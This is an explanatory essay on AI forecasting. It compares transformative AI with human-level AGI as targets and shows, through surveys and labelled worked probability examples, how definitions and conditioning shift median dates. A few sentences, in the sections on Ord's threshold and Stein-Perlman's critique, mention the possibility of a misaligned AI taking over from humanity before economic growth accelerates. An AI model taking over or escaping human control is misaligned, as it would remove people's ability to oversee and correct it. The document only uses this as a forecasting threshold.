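# Transformative AI and Human-Level AGI as Forecasting Targets: How the Definition Changes the Date

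## What transformative AI and human-level AGI mean

Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) predict different events. Some predict when human-level artificial general intelligence (here shortened to AGI) will arrive, meaning a system that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Others predict the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AGI is a capability target because it depends only on what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. TAI is on its face an impact target, since AI must first have changed the economy or society.

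Forecasts of human-level AGI and transformative AI can seem to contradict each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, reports that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years. It also reports that the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expects AI in 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century", which seems a small effect for ten years of human-level machines. But the laboratory leaders are dating the first system with a certain ability, while the panel is rating how far AI will have changed society by a fixed year. The two forecasts can both be right if firms and governments need a decade or more to put such systems to work. They don't show whether the panel also doubts the laboratories' dates.

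### Karnofsky's two definitions

The term TAI comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a word for the AI developments that would affect the most people most deeply. He began from the largest changes in history and considered whether AI could bring about another. His rough definition follows directly: TAI is AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgment, he added a detailed version, under which any one of three conditions is enough:

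- AI systems could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology, and that technology eventually gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of those revolutions.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of world wages, or both.
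- Technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about jobs and wages is a capability target, met once AI systems could do the work at a price near the human one, even if nobody hires them. The conditions about science and about surveillance or weapons are harder to classify, since each refers to a transition, and no one can confirm that a technology drove a transition until it is well under way. Karnofsky granted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, but he thought anything meeting the detailed version would quite likely meet the rough one. A sceptic about the economic effects of AI could accept that machines will be able to do half the world's paid work and still reject that inference.

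He meant TAI to be less restrictive than AGI. A machine that could do any intellectual task a human can would probably satisfy the condition about jobs and wages, so AGI would normally count as TAI. But TAI need not be AGI, because AI could transform the world from a small number of domains. One of his examples is a set of systems that read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, while lacking many other human abilities. Another is a leap in surveillance, if machines take over interpreting large amounts of data. The breadth of the term also mattered to his forecast, which relied on there being many paths to TAI, including some that do not require machines to replicate most of what a human brain does.

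That forecast, from May 2016, gave TAI at least a 10% probability of arriving within 20 years, so by 2036. Karnofsky called the figure moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would yield at least 1%. Because the forecast is a minimum probability, it doesn't show when he thought TAI would become more likely than not. He based it partly on a poll about a stricter target. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median answer among a group of highly cited AI researchers was a 10% chance by 2024 of a machine able to do most human professions. If that estimate is right, TAI, a looser target that includes such a machine, has at least a 10% chance by the same year. Karnofsky did not give the poll much weight because he suspected the respondents had answered without much thought. He gave more weight to long discussions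 with a few AI researchers, though he admitted they were close friends and not a representative sample.

### When a transformation counts as having arrived

A date for TAI may mark when a sufficiently powerful system first exists, or a much later year when its effects appear in output, wages or health. Readers of Karnofsky's definition had trouble with this distinction and with the size of the change he had in mind. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because people so often talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two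 world wars.

Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact of transformative AI to have happened by the forecast date. Developments in AI need only have more or less "locked in" that impact by then, just as events up to 1810 may have all but guaranteed the effects of the industrial revolution, most of which came later. But someone in 1810 would have had very little evidence for judging whether an industrial transformation was now inevitable. A lock-in date can be identified only in hindsight, so it is a poor basis for a forecast that anyone hopes to score.

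Other writers avoid the problem by dating TAI from the system's development. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, distinguishes the date TAI is developed from the date it transforms society. It cites a definition from the research organisation Epoch, which describes TAI as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if it were widely deployed. Because the deployment is hypothetical, this definition makes TAI a capability target, though it still measures that capability by comparison with a historical event.

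The choice can change which target comes first. If TAI arrives when a system sufficient to cause the transformation first exists, it cannot come later than human-level AGI, provided that AGI is itself sufficient, and it may come earlier through a narrower system. If TAI arrives when the transformation is plain to see, it may come after AGI by as long as the economy takes to adopt the technology and reorganise around it. Karnofsky's view that TAI is the easier target and an economist's view that it is more distant can therefore both be right under different definitions.

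The size of the change causes as much confusion as its timing. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) observed that people who call AI transformative often leave unclear how much change they mean. In their scheme, every transformative technology produces practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo, but technologies differ in how broad and how extreme that change is. Narrowly transformative AI permanently alters one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. "Transformative AI" alters most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and one sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

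Only radically transformative AI matches what Karnofsky called TAI, so "TAI" can refer to two very different amounts of change. Convergence Analysis defines TAI as AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society. Electricity would meet that definition, even though the group's loose benchmarks are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The panel's "technology of the century" also seems closer to electricity than to the industrial revolution. A forecaster could expect AI to reach that level by 2040 and still think TAI in Karnofsky's sense is unlikely by then.

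### Families of AGI definition

The term AGI has an equally untidy history. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a definition of 1997 that arose in discussions of international security and concerned machines usable wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need human intelligence. Forecasters today mostly draw on four families of definition. (Commercial contracts and psychometric test batteries supply others.)

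One group of definitions compares machines with ordinary workers. Müller and Bostrom avoided the words "artificial general intelligence" in their poll of 2012 and 2013, because existing terms would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They later regretted leaving "most" undefined, since it could mean most professions or the professions in which most people work. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. The complaint was fair, because a typical human cannot perform surgery, and the definition makes better sense if the comparison is with a typical surgeon. The term HLMI has also become ambiguous, because the later AI Impacts surveys use it for machines that do every task better and more cheaply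 than human workers, which is a far higher standard. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was largely drafted by language models under human review, at one point use Müller and Bostrom's wording to describe a result from those later surveys.

A second family of definitions refers to economic value. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition requires autonomy, so a system that does excellent work under constant human direction would not qualify. The charter does not specify which work counts as valuable, how much of it is "most", or which humans the systems must outperform. It does predict that AI will have broad societal impact before AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since been less definite about the target. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's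 the Finish Line?* quotes him as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a scale that rates systems separately on performance and generality. An Emerging system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system exceeds everyone. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best fits many earlier conceptions of AGI and may bring rapid social change. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the Emerging level, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment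 and Governance* (2025). The levels are capability targets by design, since one of the scale's principles is to focus on "potential, not deployment", according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more specification and that the scheme has no set procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks behind them.

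The same laboratory has since proposed a different human yardstick. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. It would compare a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, rather than with the "skilled adults" of 2023. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the sample median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. Even with good measurements, this standard is ambiguous, because the claim is true of each faculty separately but not necessarily of all ten together. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would equal or beat a given person on all ten only if that person scored at or below the median on all ten. If the faculties were statistically independent, about one person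 in a thousand would do so (0.5 to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but still well under half.

The most demanding definitions compare machines with the best people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, counts as AGI "AIs at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". A reader of its blog objected that "virtually" needs a number, since the last percentage point may be much harder than the one before it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses the same phrase in a capability trajectory in which AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It describes the economy separately, in scenarios that range from a boom with people still involved in most tasks to widespread displacement of labour.

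The four families differ most in what they leave open.

| Definition | Which humans | Physical tasks | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Typical | Part of many professions; how many must be covered depends on "most" | No condition | No separate condition |
| OpenAI charter | Open | In or out, depending on which work makes up "most" | No condition | No separate condition |
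| Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults, by percentile | Optional | No condition | No separate condition |
| AI Futures Project | Top experts | Out | No condition | No separate condition |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that in the DeepMind scheme, the ability to act in the physical world makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for generality. A system confined to a computer could therefore qualify as AGI even if plumbers, nurses and builders all kept working as before. Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages does not exempt physical work, but a system without a body might still meet it if office work alone accounted for more than half of world wages.

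The two targets differ more sharply on cost. Karnofsky required AI to do the work at roughly the human price, and none of the four AGI definitions has a similar requirement. A system that did a lawyer's job at a hundred times a lawyer's fee would count towards AGI but change very little. Unreliability would also limit a system's impact, because an employer who must check every answer saves less labour than the average quality of the answers suggests. Some AGI definitions do cover reliability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one by the psychologist Gary Marcus that requires "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues treat response speed as a separate measurement, and they recommend that anyone who wants to predict economic impact test systems on real workflows as well as on their cognitive tests.

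### Capability, deployment and societal transformation

Sarma and colleagues at RAND sort forecasts by which of three events they predict, whatever term the forecasts use. Capability existence is the first time a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when that ability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. The onset of societal transformation is when AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. Computer scientists typically forecast capability existence, and economists economic transformation. In the team's hypothetical example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may both be correct.

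The evidence on how long the intervals last is mixed. Electricity raised productivity in American manufacturing two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted it. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help deploy itself. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that future intervals will match past ones.

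The scheme's "onset of societal transformation" requires only measurable effects on productivity or labour markets, a much lower bar than a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. It could therefore precede TAI in Karnofsky's sense by decades, or occur without TAI ever following, so a forecast of impact has to specify the size of the effect as well as the stage. Sarma and colleagues judge that substantial disagreement remains even when definitions are held constant, including among people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data. They base this on a reading of the literature and did not measure how much of the disagreement the definitions explain.

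### The vocabulary of forecasts

To forecast any of these concepts, a forecaster needs an operationalisation, a concrete test that stands in for the concept. A common one for TAI is a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Forecasting questions also include resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding that the event has happened.

Forecasters usually answer with a median date, the year by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. Readers easily mistake this for the year in which the forecaster expects the event. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. His new median means he thought the milestone was as likely to come after mid-2028, or never,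 as before it.

A group's forecast also depends on how the individual answers are averaged. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. They differ so much because the form accepted years as late as 5000 but none before 2012. Of the 170 respondents, seven chose "never" for the 50% mark and 28 for the 90% mark. The averages exclude these answers, which makes the group look somewhat more confident than it was.

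A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so even their HLMI dates are conditional. Someone who gave 50% by 2040 on that assumption, but also saw a 20% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent HLMI by then, should give only 40% overall (0.5 × 0.8). Respondents also estimated the chance that, once HLMI exists, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years. The median answer was 75%. That figure isn't tied to a calendar date, so someone who expected HLMI in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2300 could both give it. Similarly, forecasts of economic growth given human-level AGI concern the size of the effect, and they give a date for TAI only when combined with a separate forecast of when AGI will arrive.

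## How a change of target moves the probabilities

The worked examples below keep one person's beliefs fixed and change only the event being forecast, which isolates the effect of the choice of target. Their numbers are invented and chosen to keep the sums short. The survey results and published forecasts discussed alongside the examples are real.

### How much of the work AI must be able to do

Suppose all paid work falls into ten equally weighted groups of tasks, and a forecaster knows exactly when AI will become able to do each one. The invented dates are 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2037, 2042, 2050 and 2065. AI can do half the work in 2032, 90% of it in 2050 and all of it in 2065. A forecaster who defines TAI as AI that can do half of paid work, and AGI as AI that can do all of it, would put the two 33 years apart despite being certain of every date.

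The "every task" target is met only when AI can do the last group of tasks. If the date for that group moved from 2065 to 2095, the date for all the work would also move by 30 years, while the dates for half and 90% would not change. Uncertainty about each group also makes the strictest threshold harder to reach. If the forecaster instead gives each group an independent 90% chance of being automatable by 2040, the chance that AI can do all ten by then is about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). In practice, one advance might make several groups automatable at once, which would raise that figure, though never above 90%.

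*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) found a similar spread in 164 complete survey responses from researchers at three AI conferences in 2018. The paper defines TAI as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, which is close to Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages, but the questionnaire did not use the term. Respondents estimated when AI systems could feasibly do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. The median answers for a 50% chance were 10 years for half the tasks (2028), 25 years for 90% (2043) and 50 years for 99% (2068). By these medians, going from 90% to 99% would take another 25 years, as long as reaching 90%. Respondents saw the questions in ascending order, which may have encouraged them to spread their answers out, so the exact size of the gaps is less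 certain than the figures suggest.

### Alternative routes, lags and doubts

In the main invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each of 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2060, and a 20% chance of not arriving before 2100. The chance that AGI has arrived is therefore 20% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 60% by 2045 and 80% by 2060. The median date is 2045, when this chance first passes 50%. The chance by 2040 is still 40%, because the forecaster assigns no probability to the years between 2035 and 2045.

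The same beliefs about AGI fit at least three very different forecasts of TAI. In the first, TAI arrives with the first system sufficient for a transformation, which could be AGI or something narrower. The narrower system has an independent 30% chance of arriving in 2035 and no chance of arriving in any other year. There is a 60% chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2035 and a 70% chance that the narrower system has not, so the chance that neither has arrived is 42%. The chance of TAI is therefore 58% by 2035, and it is still 58% by 2040. Since the chance by 2030 is only 20%, the median for TAI is 2035, ten years before the median for AGI.

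This result depends on the two routes being independent. If the narrower system would appear only in futures where AGI also arrives by 2035, perhaps because both need the same breakthrough, it adds nothing to the 40% and the median for TAI goes back to 2045. If it would appear only in futures where AGI has not arrived by 2035, the two probabilities add up to 70%. A forecaster who thinks there are many paths to TAI therefore needs to consider how far those paths depend on the same advances.

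Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey offers some evidence that researchers expect a narrower route to be quicker. The median for automating 90% of tasks was 25 years if any collection of AI systems counted, and 32.5 years if a single, broadly capable system had to do them all. At 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years, which makes sense because being narrow offers little advantage when systems must do nearly everything. The means for 90% of tasks were in the opposite order, at about 65 years for the collection and 61 for the single system. A consistent forecaster could not give a later date for the collection, because a single broad system would also satisfy that question. A few very large answers can produce such a reversal, and so can discarding answers of "never", which more respondents gave for the single system.

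Now suppose that TAI arrives only when the transformation is plain to see, and that this happens either 5 or 20 years after AGI, with equal chance. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has a similarly wide guess for just one part of the delay. Ord thinks a highly intelligent system might need between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, to learn to perform at a senior level. In the invented example, each 20% chance of AGI splits into two 10% chances of transformation:

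- AGI in 2030 leads to transformation in 2035 or 2050.
- AGI in 2035 leads to transformation in 2040 or 2055.
- AGI in 2045 leads to transformation in 2050 or 2065.
- AGI in 2060 leads to transformation in 2065 or 2080.

The cumulative probability of TAI is 10% by 2035, 20% by 2040, 40% by 2050 and 50% by 2055, so the median is 2055. That is only ten years after the median for AGI, although the average lag is 12.5 years. Adding a typical lag to someone's median for AGI therefore gives only a rough estimate of their median for TAI.

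A more sceptical forecaster might accept all of this but think that AGI has only a 50% chance of leading to a transformation. Every probability of TAI in the last example then halves. The chance of TAI is 10% by 2040 and stays at or below 40% until 2100, so the forecast has no median date before 2100. This person could easily be mistaken for someone who doubts that AGI is coming, although they give it a 60% chance by 2045.

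In general, alternative routes make a date earlier, because any one of them is enough, while extra conditions, lags and doubts make it later. The date for TAI can fall before or after the date for AGI because definitions of TAI include these elements in different proportions. The elements can also offset each other. Suppose that either AGI or the narrower system can start a transformation, but people count TAI as having arrived only when they can see the result. If the result always becomes visible 5 years after the transformation starts, the median for TAI is 2040, still before AGI's 2045. If it always takes 20 years, the median is 2055.

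Whether a definition joins its criteria with "or" or "and" can change the forecast date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord describes the threshold he cares about as the point where AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. His forecast later in the essay, with a median of 2038, is for AI that could take over and is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord presents both descriptions as loose, and may not have meant anything by the change. Read literally, though, the first is met as soon as any one of its three conditions holds, while the second requires both of its conditions.

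### Medians that assume the event happens

In the main example, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If a forecast assumes that AGI will arrive by then, the other 20% is removed and the probability of each of the four dates rises from 20% to 25%. The running total now reaches 50% in 2035, so the median moves ten years earlier even though the forecaster's beliefs have not changed. The table applies the same step to the three versions of TAI.

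| Event (invented numbers) | Chance by 2040 | Chance before 2100 | Median | Median if it happens before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 40% | 80% | 2045 | 2035 |
| TAI as a sufficient system: AGI or the narrower route | 58% | 86% | 2035 | 2035 |
| TAI as visible transformation | 20% | 80% | 2055 | 2050 |
| TAI as visible transformation, which AGI causes only half the time | 10% | 40% | None before 2100 | 2050 |

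The last two rows have the same conditional median, even though one forecaster thinks visible transformation is twice as likely as the other does. A reader who saw only "2050" from each forecaster would think they agreed.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when its panel expected most panelists to agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this agreement before 2100. Assuming that it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance is only about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75).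 The unconditional median therefore falls between those years, at about 2057 if the probability rises steadily. These figures are approximate because they combine group medians rather than each expert's own answers, but 2050 is still several years too early as the date by which experts give AGI an even chance.

Forecasters also make dates conditional on the absence of delays. *Updating my AI timelines* dates TAI from the point when AI could push the growth of gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year, above 30%. The author would weakly bet on TAI before 2039, provided there are no coordinated delays or unrelated catastrophes and the whole way of thinking behind the forecast is not fundamentally wrong. The author puts the chance of such an error at 15%, which alone can make a noticeable difference. If the error meant that TAI would not come in the period at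 all, the underlying model would have to give TAI a probability of about 59% (0.5 ÷ 0.85) for the overall forecast to reach 50%. The author also says that AGI may come quite a lot sooner than TAI, since AI could be highly competent, general and dangerous well before it could cause such growth.

The AI Futures Project says in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that it had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters were assuming that they did not. The dates now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them more useful as estimates of what the technology permits, but anyone who expects regulation to slow AI down should expect the same milestones later. If governments do step in, it will also be hard to tell whether the forecast was good.

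In *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, Zach Stein-Perlman recommends clarifying the question before asking anyone for a date. Respondents should know whether to assume that no catastrophe comes first, and sometimes whether to assume that safety concerns don't slow progress. They should also know whether the question is about the event happening or only becoming feasible, and whether to give their independent impression or an all-things-considered view, which takes other people's opinions into account. Forecasters who defer to one another will appear to agree more than their own reasoning would justify.

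Even when people forecast the same precise target under the same precise conditions, they can seem to disagree more than they do, because a median gives little information about the rest of a distribution. Ord's example is Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI in the AI Futures Project's demanding sense. Its most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of the milestone arriving by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than about 25 years. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. In the invented example, two people with the same beliefs could emphasize different probabilities. One could warn that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2030, and the other could point out that it has a 40% chance of still being absent after 2045.

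### Stein-Perlman's case against both targets

Stein-Perlman thinks AGI and TAI are both poor forecasting targets because they are vague or fail to capture what matters. He objects that AGI has no standard operationalisation and emphasises generality when people should care about the level of capability. His objection to TAI is to the word "precipitates" in Karnofsky's definition. He imagines that the AI of 2025 would take ten years to transform the world if nothing better came along, whereas the AI of 2026 would take one year. The transformation comes in 2027 and the 2026 system precipitates it, but the 2025 system was already capable of precipitating one. If the 2025 system counts as TAI, the term marks a moment when little of importance happened. If it doesn't, whether a system is TAI depends partly on what other people build next. Stein-Perlman adds that some forecasters think current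 AI would eventually transform the world, so under some definitions they already believe TAI is here.

High-level machine intelligence in its strict sense, which covers every task, is a much clearer target than TAI, but Stein-Perlman says it will come after the developments that deserve attention. The ten groups of tasks show why this is plausible, since a government that planned around the invented 2065 date would see half of all paid work become automatable 33 years earlier. Kokotajlo raises the same worry about definitions of TAI based on economic growth in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, arguing that an AI takeover might happen before growth accelerates.

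Stein-Perlman suggests that forecasters might do better to predict specific capabilities, impacts or the conditions for an AI catastrophe. A good target would track something people care about and be easy to forecast. Ideally it would also be simple and depend only on the properties of the AI. He quotes the researcher Michael Aird, who thinks it may be more useful to know the order and spacing of the capability levels that come before TAI than to know when TAI will arrive. The right target also depends on the forecasting method, because comparisons between computers and the brain are most informative about human-like capabilities and economic models about growth.

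Stein-Perlman's argument is strongest for anyone with a particular decision to make. Someone preparing for automated cyberattacks has little use for the date at which AI can also teach a class or run a hotel. But some of his objections also apply to his alternatives. The conditions for a catastrophe would surely include how well people defend themselves, not just the properties of the AI. He makes a similar complaint about the "point of no return", the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much. They might lose it gradually, and predicting that day requires predicting narrower events first. Specific capabilities also need thresholds, since the date for AI that can write software will depend heavily on how much software it must write and how reliably. One commenter on the post raised the deeper difficulty that nobody knows exactly what form dangerous AI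 will take, so it may be impossible to name in advance the capabilities that matter. Stein-Perlman opens the post by saying that the question is messy and he doesn't have answers.

Ord defends the broad terms by comparing forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud. The hikers can't say which step will take them into the cloud, but because they know it lies ahead, they can plan for it and rope themselves together before they reach it. He accepts that the concept becomes much less useful near the boundary, and thinks it is already debatable whether current systems count as AGI. His defence therefore supports using AGI to plan well in advance better than it supports using AGI to score a forecast that is nearly due. He prefers his own threshold for TAI because people usually want their plans to produce results before such a dramatic change disrupts them.

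Using the same headline target in successive surveys also makes changes of opinion visible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers' date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. If the second survey had used a different question, even a better one, nobody could have separated a change of mind from a change of target. The Forecasting Research Institute also kept the respondents the same. It asked 264 experts and superforecasters one question about AI's impact in 2040 twice, nine months apart, so a change in who answered cannot explain the rise in their expectations.

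This kind of record is valuable even when the target is badly chosen, but it can't make up for the bad choice. A 13-year shift in the date for "every task" might mean that researchers expect all automation sooner, or only that they expect the slowest tasks to be automated sooner. Adding questions about intermediate milestones to the same survey would help to distinguish the two. The AI Futures Project already publishes separate dates for an automated coder, AGI and superintelligence, so readers who care about one of these milestones don't have to guess its date from a forecast of another.

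## Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do all human work. It randomly assigned respondents to a question about either tasks or occupations, so the surveys are also experiments in wording. Respondents put the occupation version between 69 and 104 years later than the task version. Both versions concern capability and cover all human work, so the time between automating half of the work and automating the rest can't explain the difference.

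### From three answers to one date

The respondents had all recently published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported on the first survey, which 352 people answered, or 21% of those invited. The 2022 survey drew 738 responses, a rate of 17%, and the 2023 survey drew 2,778, a rate of 15%. The 2023 survey recruited from six venues instead of two, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers from the added venues gave similar answers to the rest.

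Most respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group was asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. In both cases respondents were to ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both definitions in the 2023 survey also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

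Grace and colleagues adapted their definition of HLMI from Müller and Bostrom's less demanding one, and noted that easier definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom's survey did produce an earlier date (2040, compared with 2061 for the 2016 survey), but the two surveys also had different respondents and took place in different years.

Nobody simply named a year for HLMI or FAOL. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years. The other half received the years and filled in the probabilities. The team then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, which gives a smooth curve for the chance that the milestone has arrived by any given year, and averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's chance of arrival by year t, the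 combined forecast from n respondents is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the 50% year is the first year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. This can behave oddly when people disagree. With two respondents, one certain of 2030 and the other certain of 2130, the combined curve reaches 50% in 2030 and then stays there for a century.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
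| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

(The 2016 counts include answers that the team later removed as invalid.)

Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% year moved 48 years earlier for FAOL and 13 years earlier for HLMI. Much of this difference may come from the shape of the forecast curves, rather than from researchers changing their minds far more about occupations than about tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the team's method on the 2023 answers. In his results, the chance of HLMI rises from 20% to 50% in 16 years (2031 to 2047), while the same rise for FAOL takes 59 years (2051 to 2110, compared with a published 50% year of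 2116). A given change in probability therefore moves the FAOL date nearly four times as far as the HLMI date, which is about the ratio of 48 to 13. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks included in both surveys moved earlier by an average of only one year.

AI Impacts has since run a fourth survey, in which the 50% year for HLMI was 2042. It published the results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they predate the developments of 2025 and 2026.

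### Why the gap is a puzzle

In all three surveys, respondents forecast FAOL later than HLMI, although the definitions suggest it should arrive before HLMI or soon after. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can do the tasks that make up any occupation, and FAOL might be expected to come first because it requires only that the machines could be built. At the 50% mark, FAOL trails HLMI by 77, 104 and 69 years. At the 10% mark, it trails by only 11, 21 and 10 years, so the two groups of respondents differ much less about how soon full automation could conceivably come than about when it becomes likely.

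The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appeared across respondents with different backgrounds. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected HLMI in 74 years and FAOL in 169.

Respondents also gave later dates for automating even a single occupation than for machines doing every task. The same survey asked when machines could fully automate the job of AI researcher. Grace and colleagues report answers of between 80 and 124 years depending on the region, although the combined forecast had machines doing every task, including AI research, within 45 years. In 2023, respondents again dated the automation of both surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI.

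The 2023 survey also provided a third, cruder estimate. Respondents reported how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, and the team extrapolated linearly. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the HLMI date, because each projection concerns one research area and nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

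### Possible explanations

The survey team writes that it does not know what explains the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is by definition a framing effect, but calling it that doesn't explain why the word "occupation" should add seventy years. Respondents may not regard an occupation as the sum of its tasks. They might grant that a machine could read every scan and make every incision better than a surgeon, yet doubt that it could take over the surgeon's job, which includes responsibility for deciding what to do next. The gap would then reflect different beliefs about two events, though the definitions give little reason for the difference.

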